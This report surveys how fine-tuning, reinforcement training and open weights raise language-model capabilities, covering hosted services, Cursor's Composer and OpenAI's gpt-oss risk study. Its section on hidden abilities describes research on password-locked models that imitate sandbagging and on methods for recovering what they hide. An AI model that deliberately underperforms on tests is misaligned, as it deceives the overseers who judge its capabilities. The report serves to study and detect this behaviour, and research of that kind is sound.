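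Reinforcement fine-tuning is most useful when checking an answer is easier than writing one. However, a grader's mistakes do more damage in training than in repeated sampling. A verifier that accepts a wrong answer after repeated sampling gives the customer one bad answer, while a grader that keeps rewarding a certain kind of wrong answer during training makes the model give that kind more often.

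Some services also offer direct preference optimization, in which the customer supplies pairs of answers and marks the better one.

### Which models customers could train in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. According to its schedule, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027.

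Existing fine-tuned copies keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. It will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, so a copy of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned earlier that month would work for less than two weeks.

The choice of models was already narrow. One customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, counted only the GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. Another guessed that OpenAI was short of processors. A customer in a separate thread, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, suspected that the company wanted to save money.

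Other companies still offer training, mostly on older or smaller models. The table combines the lists from Microsoft and Google Cloud with two for Bedrock, a service run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. These two come from AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* and *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026).

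| Service | Models customers can train | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and smaller versions of both | Supervised; also preference pairs, except on GPT-4o mini |
| Microsoft Foundry | o4-mini and, with restricted access, GPT-5 | Reinforcement |
| Microsoft Foundry | Four open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b | Supervised |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Reinforcement |
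| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku, several of Amazon's own models, and Llama 3.1 to 3.3 | Supervised |
| Amazon Bedrock | Open-weight models, including gpt-oss and Qwen | Reinforcement |

Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 appears on the Microsoft or AWS lists. Claude 3 Haiku, the only Anthropic model on Bedrock's list, dates from March 2024. Anthropic announced fine-tuning for it as a preview that year in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*.

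Training access also tends to arrive late. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but Microsoft (2026) did not announce the general release of reinforcement fine-tuning for it until the end of May 2026, and access was still restricted. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5 from its own API in December 2026.

Some Google customers had a similar problem. *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a forum post, describes a business service that one customer ran on tuned copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google planned to shut that model down in June 2026, and the customer could not yet tune any Gemini 3 model to replace it. In *Allowlist request*, another customer had run out of ways to improve the prompts for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and asked Google for permission to tune it.

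Customers who do get access still work within limits that the provider sets:

- Method: on Foundry, customers can train GPT-4.1 on examples or preferences but not with a grader, and GPT-5 only with a grader.
- Data and scale: Microsoft accepts files of up to 512 MB and at most 256 examples per training step. Google limits the number and size of files in each prompt.
- Price: Google charges 1.5 times the base price for requests to tuned models from Gemini 3 onwards. Microsoft charges an hourly hosting fee for a deployed copy, even if nobody uses it.
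- Continuation: Microsoft removes a deployment after 15 days without use, although the customer can deploy the copy again. Customers can train a tuned copy further only if it is based on an OpenAI model.

A provider can also extend access. Microsoft gave current customers more time to train two models, according to its blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

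### Reported gains

Many of the published results come from the companies that sell the service or from their early customers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025) reports a gain that, if relative, would raise a model from 30% to 50%, or from 50% to 83%. Techzine's *Microsoft expands fine-tuning capabilities in Azure AI Foundry* reports that early testers of OpenAI's reinforcement service claimed a 40% improvement over models without fine-tuning. Readers can't convert either figure into percentage points without the starting scores.

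Both figures also compare a tuned model with its own base model, but a customer who could use a stronger model without tuning needs to compare the tuned model with that one. AWS promotes the service partly as a way to use smaller, faster models, and Microsoft lists shorter prompts and quicker replies among the benefits. A small tuned model that matches a large one saves money, but it does not raise the best score available to the customer.

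The studies described earlier suggest smaller gains. In the HarnessX experiments, training added far less than better scaffolds did. METR's gain on GPT-4, which came partly from training through OpenAI's service, was not statistically significant. These studies covered general agent tasks, so a company with thousands of examples of one narrow task might gain more.

### Turning rare successes into reliable ones

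Customers can also create training examples from the model's own answers. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem in 2% of attempts, and a program can check the answers. Out of 50,000 attempts, about 1,000 will be right. The customer can then fine-tune the model on only those 1,000 answers, a number in line with Microsoft's recommendation.

If the training works, the model gives right answers much more often on the first attempt. With repeated sampling alone, the customer would have to pay for about 200 attempts at every new problem to be nearly sure of a right answer. The 50,000 training attempts cost as much as sampling 250 problems this way, so training may be cheaper for a customer with more problems than that, depending on the cost of the training job and how reliable the model becomes. The trained model also does not need a verifier for each new answer, so training can help with problems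 that nobody can check quickly, provided they resemble the ones used in training.

A poor verifier reduces the benefit. As in repeated sampling, a verifier that accepts just 1% of wrong answers would leave a third of the accepted answers wrong, and the model would then train on those wrong answers.

An uneven success rate is also a problem. Suppose the customer has the model attempt each of 500 problems 100 times, and it succeeds 20% of the time on 50 of them and never on the other 450. The customer collects 1,000 right answers, all for the 50 problems the model could already solve.

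Li and Liu use a standard formula to show how far reinforcement training can shift these probabilities. Training usually rewards good answers while penalising the model for moving too far from its original behavior. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the best balance between the two is

new odds of a right answer = old odds × *e*^(1/*β*)

*β* sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller *β* allows a larger shift. A 2% success rate means odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying those odds by 441 gives 9 to 1, or a 90% success rate. The table applies the same factor to other starting rates.

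| Success rate before training | Expected right answers in 50,000 attempts | Success rate after multiplying the odds by 441 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10,000 | 99% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 31% |
| One in a million | 0.05 | 0.04% |
| Zero | 0 | 0% |

The last column shows an ideal result that real training may not reach. Training can reward only the answers that the model produces. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts, 50,000 attempts have about a 5% chance of including a right answer, so the grader would probably have nothing to reward.

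### Elicitation and creation

This limit is the basis of Li and Liu's distinction between eliciting a capability and creating one. Training elicits a capability if it makes behavior more reliable that the model could already produce within a practical budget. It creates a capability if it brings new behavior within reach. Li and Liu describe four situations:

- The model already produces the behavior reliably under ordinary use, as with many kinds of formatting or style. Training makes it more consistent.
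- The model produces the behavior rarely, but often enough to find by repeated sampling. Training can make it common.
- The behavior depends on a series of unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling almost never completes it. Someone has to change how the model generates its attempts, for instance by saving promising partial solutions or giving it tools.
- The behavior is out of reach for the current model, budget and training process. The model needs new information, a different design or more basic training.

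Li and Liu argue that when fine-tuning makes an existing ability reliable, people often think it has created a new one, because the score can rise sharply. The test that Kim and colleagues applied to scaffolds also works here. If the original model succeeds given enough attempts, the training has probably just made an existing ability reliable.

A model that rarely completes a task may still find a solution if each step can be checked. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in ten million attempts, so sampling 50,000 full answers would almost certainly yield nothing to reward. But if a program can check each step and continue only from correct ones, the model needs about five attempts per step, or 50 in total. A customer could run that search through an ordinary API and then submit the successful solutions as examples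 for supervised fine-tuning.

Li and Liu argue that the effect of training depends on where the answers come from, so they reject the division, often made, between supervised training as imitation and reinforcement as discovery. Supervised training on examples from a human expert or a stronger model can teach a model things it would never have produced itself. Reinforcement that stays close to the original model may only make existing answers more common.

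One objection is that reinforcement learning does create abilities, especially in mathematics and programming, where a checker can reward solutions that no person has demonstrated. Li and Liu agree that this can happen, but attribute it to combining rewards with search, tools or new information. Their argument is theoretical, and the boundary they draw depends on how many attempts someone can make. A behavior that appears once in 10,000 attempts is within reach for someone who can make 50,000, but not for someone who can make only 100. The distinction is therefore more useful for explaining a particular gain than for dividing abilities into two fixed groups.

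### Models with a hidden ability

It is hard to know how much of a model's existing ability a technique has brought out, because nobody knows the model's full ability. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so researchers can test whether a technique raises the score without the password to the same level. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning did so reliably.

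*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, compared several ways to recover hidden abilities from models that imitate sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Fine-tuning worked on both multiple-choice questions and programming. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions for some models, but not on programming. Activation steering, which adds a fixed amount to the model's internal values while it runs, failed on both.

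Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, challenged the result for internal edits. They recorded a model's internal values when it answered honestly and when it held back, and found the direction in which the two sets differed. They then set the value along that direction to its honest level, instead of adding a fixed amount.

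In one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the value was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value reached roughly +31, about 61% of the way to the unlocked level. Because zero is below that threshold, setting the value to zero recovered only 26% of the hidden performance, while setting it to +68 recovered nearly all of it.

The table compares the methods. Its middle column is inferred from how each one works.

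| Method | Least access needed | Multiple-choice questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Chat only | Worked on some models | Failed |
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning API | Worked | Worked |
| Adding a fixed amount to internal values | Open weights | Failed | Failed |
| Setting internal values to their honest level | Open weights | Recovered 94–101% of the gap on eleven models | Worked on three specialised coding models, less reliably on others |

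The eleven models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. A result above 100% means the edited model did slightly better than it had with the password. On models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, the method recovered 99% and 94% of the gap for two versions of Mistral-7B, but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. It failed on models with a different kind of lock, circuit breaking, which disrupted the internal values again after each edit.

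Setting internal values doesn't require correct answers and can work with as few as two to five pairs of recordings, but each pair includes a case in which the model behaves honestly. The researchers knew how to produce an honest case because they had built the locks themselves, while someone testing an unfamiliar model might not know how.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried another kind of internal edit in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They prompted four models of 20 to 70 billion parameters to give wrong answers, and looked for changes in how the models' attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of the text, worked together. They then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections to their usual group. This recovered more accuracy than switching off the same number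 of random heads, though the size of the gain varied by model. Accuracy on honest answers fell by at most 1.25 points. Adding the method to existing ones, including some that change the weights, improved the results further.

These experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning can bring out an ability that prompting misses. They do not show that fine-tuning can create an ability, since every model already had it. They also may not show how easily fine-tuning would reveal an ability that a model had learned to hide during its main training, because most of the password locks came from brief additional training, which may be easier to undo.

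### Whether missing fine-tuning access matters

*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, argues that outside safety researchers could fall far behind developers' own staff if they cannot use the best models. The post lists five causes in order of expected severity: models that developers never release, delays before release, safeguards, costs and limits on use, and a lack of techniques such as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning comes last because developers already train their models well for their own work, and the post predicts that most of that ability will carry over to outsiders' tasks.

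The author concedes that outsiders may do different work, such as policy analysis or research whose results are hard to check, but doubts that fine-tuning access would solve the problem, because outsiders often lack a good grader for such work too. The author suggests that outsiders write tests and training tasks for developers to use. Any improvement would then appear in the next model's launch score rather than in the current model's enhancement gap, and the developer would decide whether and when to do the training.

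The argument is more convincing for general research assistance than for specialised work. A developer cannot train a model on a company's private records or unusual procedures unless the company shares them. Long prompts and scaffolds can supply some of that information, but fine-tuning can use more examples than fit in a prompt.

One reply to the post distinguishes using models to do work from studying the models themselves. The commenter considers both about equally important, and argues that studying models depends much more on fine-tuning, access to internal values, and the ability to write the start of a model's reply. The password experiments support this view, because researchers had to train the locks into downloadable models and then remove them by further training or internal edits. An outsider with ordinary API access could not repeat that work on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

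The same commenter expects developers to build safer fine-tuning services eventually, because they will want systems that stay secure even if an employee is untrustworthy. Trusted outside groups could then use those systems at little extra cost. The commenter acknowledges that such services could leak trade secrets and make misuse easier. OpenAI's decision to close its public service leaves most outsiders with fewer ways to train a closed model than they had in 2025, though it does not rule out private access for selected researchers.

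## What holders of open weights can add

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep training it after its developer closes a service or retires a version. They can use any method they can program, on as much data as they can pay to process. Documented results suggest that this freedom brings large gains mainly to teams with a narrow goal, suitable data and a lot of computing power.

### What the weights make possible

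Hosted services offer only limited versions of the following, or none at all:

- Continued pretraining: the holder resumes the original kind of training on a large body of text, to add knowledge of a field or a language.
- Long reinforcement learning: the holder chooses the reward, the training method and the number of steps, and can update every parameter instead of a small add-on.
- Merging: the holder combines two models or parts of them. In the simplest version, the models have the same structure and weights *W*₁ and *W*₂, and the merged model uses *λW*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*W*₂, where *λ* sets the share of each.
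- Compression: the holder removes parameters or stores them less precisely, so the model needs less memory.
- Editing internals: the holder changes values inside the model while it runs, or switches off some of its components, as in the experiments with hidden abilities.
- Private sampling: the holder can generate as many answers as the hardware allows, without message caps or rate limits.

Holders who sample privately also have controls that developers have removed from their newest hosted models, such as temperature settings, token probabilities and prefilled replies. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's two open-weight models also show their full reasoning.

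Compression mostly lowers the cost of running a model. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion parameters. OpenAI stores most of them at 4.25 bits each, so the model takes up about 65 GB and fits on one processor with 80 GB of memory. At 16 bits each, the same parameters would take up about 234 GB and need three such processors.

Cheaper attempts can raise the best result a budget allows. Suppose compression halves the cost of an attempt without changing its 2% success rate. A budget that used to pay for 50 attempts now pays for 100, and the chance of at least one right answer rises from 64% to 87%.

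*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews about 550 papers published between 2019 and 2024 to find out how researchers use this freedom. It compares 258 papers that used open models in ways that required the weights with 137 papers that used closed models. It sorts all the uses into eight kinds, of which five require the weights, two mostly require them, and one, prompting, does not. The last column of the table is inferred from how each use works.

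| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Are weights necessary? | Effect on what the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Mostly | Improves performance on chosen tasks |
| Examining internals | 27% | Mostly | Indirect, by showing how the model works |
| Compression | 27% | Yes | Lowers the cost of each answer |
| Other modifications | 16% | Yes | Varies |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | Yes | Adds knowledge |
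| Combining models | 8% | Yes | Joins abilities, such as handling text and images |
| Testing hardware | 1% | Yes | None directly |
| Prompting | Not counted | No | Draws out existing ability |

Many papers appear in more than one row. Researchers who used closed models did little besides prompt them. Miller and colleagues had to search separately for papers that fine-tuned a closed model, and found eight.

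These shares measure popularity, not how much each use improves a model. Continued pretraining may be rare because it takes so much data and computing power, which academic groups often lack. Most of the open models in the review had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough for one processor or a few. The difference between what API users and holders of open weights can do also reflects what companies choose to sell. Miller and colleagues point out that a developer could offer much deeper access through an API, but that concerns about intellectual property and revenue discourage developers from doing so.

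Fine-tuning can make an open model outperform much more general closed models in a narrow field. For example, researchers at Ohio State University built a chemistry dataset and trained several open models on it. One of these models outperformed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks.

### Composer, a coding model built on Kimi K2.5

Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has documented a much larger effort. Its Composer 2 model, released in March 2026, starts from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages:

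1. Cursor tested possible base models on its own code and chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token.
2. It continued the pretraining on a large collection of text made up mostly of code. Most of this training used passages of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended the length to 256,000, and a final one used examples of specific coding tasks.
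3. It applied reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools that customers' agents have. The model attempted each task several times, and training updated all its parameters in favour of the better solutions. The reward covered the quality of the code and also the model's speed and communication.

Cursor tested the value of the second stage on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted Cursor's code better after pretraining also earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning. The experiment was small, with only three copies of one model, but it suggests that customers of a hosted reinforcement learning service miss part of the benefit if they cannot do the pretraining first.

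Cursor also trained the model to write a summary when a task grows too long to process at once, and to continue from that summary. If the attempt succeeds, training rewards the summaries along with the code, so the model learns which details to keep. Cursor found that this led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than asking for a summary with a separate prompt. An API customer can write software that requests summaries, but cannot train the model to write better ones.

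The table compares Composer 2 with its base model and with GPT-5.4, a leading closed model at the time. CursorBench uses tasks from the company's engineers, SWE-bench Multilingual uses bugs in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench uses command-line tasks.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Kimi K2.5, in Cursor's software | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4, in Cursor's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
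| CursorBench | None | 36.0% | 61.3% | 63.9% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0% | 65.1% | 73.7% | 76.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | 50.8% | 47.3% | 61.7% | 66.5% |

When every model ran in Cursor's software, the training added 25.3 points on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. But if Moonshot's own 73.0% is used as the launch score, the enhancement gap on SWE-bench Multilingual is only 0.7 points. Kimi K2.5 scored 7.9 points lower in Cursor's software than in Moonshot's test, so much of the training's gain on this benchmark may have come from fitting the model to that software.

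The largest gain, 25 points, is on CursorBench, the benchmark most like the training. Its tasks require a median of 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two versions of SWE-bench, and their instructions are shorter and vaguer. Cursor argues that these tasks match real work better and that, because they are private, they cannot leak into anyone's training data. But Cursor designed the benchmark, the training sessions and the software together, so the gain is mainly evidence of how far a company can fit a model to its own product.

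The report also offers evidence on whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Cursor found that both the average score and the best score among several attempts rose during training. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's short summary of the work, Rush takes this as a sign that the model learned new ways to solve problems.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Suppose the model gets 16 attempts at a task, and training raises its success rate per attempt from 1% to 20%. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds then rises from 15% to 97%, even though the model could already solve the task. Giving the original model many more attempts, as Kim and colleagues did in their test of scaffolds, could show whether training added a new ability or made an existing one more reliable.

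Composer 2.5, the next version, uses the same Kimi K2.5 weights. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and it scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. That widens the lead over Moonshot's figure to 6.8 points. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* adds outside support for the improvement, reporting that Composer 2.5 ranks third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

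Cursor used 85% of Composer 2.5's compute for its own additional training. If the other 15% is what Moonshot used to develop Kimi K2.5, Cursor used almost six times as much compute as Moonshot. The techniques in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues usually took less than 1% of the original compute. Composer 2.5 is therefore closer to a second development project than to ordinary fine-tuning, and its scores are weak evidence of what a small team could achieve.

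GPT-5.4 still scored higher than Composer 2 on all three benchmarks in the table. Cursor's main gain was a strong coding model that costs less to run. Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Two hundred attempts that would cost about $204 on GPT-6 Astra would cost about $10 on Composer 2.5 with the same number of tokens. This difference could matter a great deal for tasks where a program can check the answers.

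The project is also hard to classify as either open-we,ight or hosted training. Moonshot said in a public post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's platform under a commercial agreement. Fireworks generated the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, while Cursor's software updated the weights. Cursor sells the finished model, Composer, through its own product, so users cannot retrain it as Cursor retrained Kimi. Cursor is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

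### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how much outsiders could enhance an open model's capabilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They chose these fields because of the potential for serious harm, but the study is also one of the most direct attempts to measure how far an open model can be enhanced.

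The team imagined an adversary with technical skill, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialised data and at least $1 million for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The $1 million is an assumed budget, not the measured cost of OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $4.2 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. At that price, $1 million would buy about a quarter as much computing time.

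Wallace and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser, and another on 264 cybersecurity exercises with a command line, standard security tools and a browser that blocked sites containing the solutions. They also trained the model to stop refusing requests, as holders of open weights generally can, so part of the improvement comes from willingness to answer rather than new ability.

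### The biology results

The table compares the biology version with human experts and with o3, which was then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. It combines results from the study and OpenAI's model card.

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two | About equal |
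| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert | Lower | Lower |
| Problems in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Lower | Lower |
| Long written answers | About 20% | Higher | Lower |

The model did well on questions it could answer from knowledge or a web search, but less well on working out why an experiment had failed. Early tests had shown this weakness, so the team created extra training data on faulty protocols, but the model still did not reach the expert level.

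SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about as high as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that also had a browser. In a wider assessment that included longer tasks and manual testing, SecureBio rated the fine-tuned model below o3 in reliability and depth.

Majority voting did not raise the score on the practical knowledge test, even when more copies of the model answered each question.

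Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to the browser and to the model no longer refusing requests, so reinforcement learning on biology itself may have added less than the overall rise in scores suggests. Customers of a hosted model can often add a search tool without access to the weights, although they cannot train the model to use it better.

### The cybersecurity results

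The cybersecurity version improved very little. On professional-level exercises that the team had kept out of training, it scored slightly higher than the released model, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored 3 points below o3, which had no extra cybersecurity training in this study. On five simulated computer networks, where a model has to combine many steps, no model completed any scenario unaided. The study and the model card give conflicting accounts of whether any model succeeded with hints.

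Browsing did not help much. The trained model did not try to use the browser in 74% of its attempts, and a search produced useful information in only 4%. Most failures had causes unrelated to computer security: the model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, ignored hints or gave up too early on a good approach. Because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to act as an agent, Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that 264 more exercises did not remove these faults.

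The team also tried three other ways to raise the scores:

- training on successful runs by a stronger OpenAI model
- having gpt-oss propose several next steps and choose the best one
- allowing more complete attempts at each exercise

None added more than four points in the tests they ran. To estimate how many attempts would be enough, they adjusted the formula for repeated sampling:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

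The added exponent *α* accounts for attempts that fail in similar ways. If *α* is 1, the ordinary formula applies. If *α* is 0.5, 100 attempts help only as much as 10 independent ones. The team estimated from the scores they had that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional exercises.

They call this estimate naive because it extends a fitted curve, but it still shows why private sampling matters. Someone with the weights can run hundreds of attempts overnight on a problem they can test on their own machine. Making that many attempts would be much less practical where each one has visible consequences.

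### What the gpt-oss study can support

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach its threshold for high risk in either field, even after the extra training, and released the model. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but it asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It did not adopt a recommendation to use stronger scaffolds in all the tests.

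That omission matters because the study tried only a small part of what weights allow. Its scaffolds were simple, its specialised data was limited, and it did no additional pretraining. The results are therefore lower bounds on how much capability holders of open weights can add, although the study's training software was probably better than what most outsiders have.

The comparison with other open models is uneven because the team did not give DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking the same training, and on the internal biology tests those three models also had no browser. Still, on most tests at least one of them scored close to gpt-oss. With the same training and a browser, they would probably have scored higher, which strengthens OpenAI's claim that its release added little to what people could already download. Because the other models lacked this training, the study does not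 show that open models in general would have stayed below o3 with it.

The adversary's small gains with gpt-oss also depend on the starting point. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning, using methods similar to those for o3, so the adversary's training repeated much of that work. Kimi K2.5 had not been trained this way for Cursor's product, and Cursor also used proportionally far more compute than the adversary did. A holder of weights is likely to gain most on tasks that the original developer neglected.

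Finally, the finding that a fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below o3 concerns two models from 2025 and does not transfer to the open models of late 2026, which start from a much higher level. The method transfers better. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can train the model the way a capable outsider would and measure the resulting capabilities.

### Who can use the weights

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the people who might use open weights into four types. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a developer that gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model before publishing the weights. It mainly addresses misuse, but the same types describe legitimate users. The last column of the table is inferred from each type's resources.

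| Type | Resources | Likely improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Existing software for running models | Better prompts; versions that others have already improved |
| Skilled developers | One machine and public tools for fine-tuning | Small add-ons, merged models and compressed versions |
| Professional teams | Engineers who can retrain a whole model and build agents | Full fine-tuning, internal edits and specialised scaffolds |
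| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's | Continued pretraining and long reinforcement learning |

The size of the model determines how much each type can do. The smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 GB of memory, which an ordinary user can afford. Kimi K2.5 is about 50 times as large. It uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, which reduces computation, but the hardware must still store all of them. At 4 bits each, they take up 520 GB, which requires seven processors with 80 GB of memory each.

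Seven processors would cost about $175,000, excluding servers, at the price of about $25,000 each that Solaiman and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 405B. Retraining needs much more memory, because the software also has to store the changes it is calculating. If the memory needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters, retraining all of Kimi K2.5 would take about 104 processors, which would cost $2.6 million. As with Llama, renting the processors or training only an add-on would cost much less.

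Hardware is only part of what a team needs. Cursor spread its Composer 2 training over computing centres in three regions and built a system that runs hundreds of thousands of separate coding environments. It also had engineers' real sessions to base its tests on. A team with the same processors but without suitable tasks and a reliable way to score them would probably gain much less.

For these reasons, Tse and colleagues expect that mainly well-resourced actors will be able to modify the largest open models. But once one team has modified a model, it can publish the new weights for people who could never have trained the model themselves. If training costs $1 million and 10,000 people use the new version, that is $100 per user. Each user still needs hardware to run the model or a company to host it.

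An ordinary user of an open model may therefore see sudden improvements without learning any new technique, much as chat users do when a developer updates its application. With an open model, however, any capable team can supply the improvement, and the original developer cannot prevent or withdraw it. Teams do not always share their work. Cursor, for example, kept its version, Composer, inside its own product.

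The fact that one team's work can reach many users also affects how to test an open model. Tse and colleagues recommend judging it by what a well-resourced actor could get the model to do, which is one reason they set lower risk thresholds for open models than for hosted ones.

### Whether developers can lower the ceiling

A developer that wants to publish weights without a particular ability has two main options. It can keep the relevant material out of the model's training data, or it can train the finished model in a way that makes the ability hard to restore.

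The first option is data filtering, in which the developer removes documents on a hazardous subject before pretraining so that the model never learns their contents. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences, citing several studies, including *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues. In those studies, filtered models were much more resistant to later training in the hazardous ability than models that had learned the material and been corrected afterwards. Filtering did not lower their performance on unrelated tasks.

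This is probably because a correction can hide knowledge without removing it, so a little further training brings it back. With a filtered model, someone has to find the missing material and teach it to the model from scratch.

However, a filtered model can still use information that a person pastes into a prompt or that a search tool finds, so a scaffold can, without any training, restore part of what the developer removed. Researchers also do not know exactly which documents produce which abilities. Filtering probably works best for knowledge that comes from a recognisable set of texts. A developer could hardly remove general programming skill without damaging the model, because that skill comes from so much ordinary material.

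The gpt-oss study had a less encouraging result. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The two performed about equally well on biology, so halving the data had no visible effect.

That comparison is weak evidence against filtering in general, because the two models differed in other ways and half of the biology data remained. Wallace and colleagues infer from the small effect of removing half the data that an outsider who added it back might not gain much. They did not test this, and they list additional pretraining among the methods that could raise the model's abilities further.

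Filtering therefore mostly makes an ability harder to restore, because someone with the weights, the missing documents and enough computing power can continue the pretraining. It lowers the enhancement ceiling for people with small budgets, but a well-resourced actor may still reach the original level. Legitimate researchers in the same field also lose access to the knowledge and need the same resources to restore it.

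The second option, tamper-resistant training, starts after pretraining and is meant to make removing a safeguard almost as expensive as training the model again. The second *International AI Safety Report*, as summarised by Tse and colleagues, describes the idea as promising but difficult to achieve reliably.

Unlearning tries to make a model forget a subject, but researchers have found that it often hides knowledge instead of deleting it. In one study, further training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading unlearning methods. Even when a model has forgotten something, a user may be able to supply the information in a prompt. Tests can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is, because they cover only some of the ways people might retrain the model.

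A newer approach tries to separate an ability from the rest of the model during pretraining. The developer trains the network so that selected knowledge collects in its own module, then leaves that module out of the published weights. So far researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale. If it works on large models, a developer could publish the reduced version and offer the complete one through an API. API customers would then have an ability that holders of the weights lacked, so the usual ordering of access levels would not hold for that ability.

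## How the limits move after release

A model's enhancement ceiling depends on the date as well as on access and budget. *K*(*t*) is the set of enhancements that someone knows by date *t*, and *P*(*a*, *t*) is the set that access level *a* permits on that date. The ceiling *U*(*a*, *b*, *t*) is the best score from any enhancement in both sets that fits within budget *b*.

*K* grows as people publish new techniques. *P* does not change for downloaded weights, because their holders can already alter everything. As long as computing does not become more expensive, therefore,

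*U*(open weights, *b*, later date) ≥ *U*(open weights, *b*, earlier date)

No such rule applies to hosted models. The host can enlarge *P* by adding a feature or shrink it by removing one, and retiring the model leaves *P* empty.

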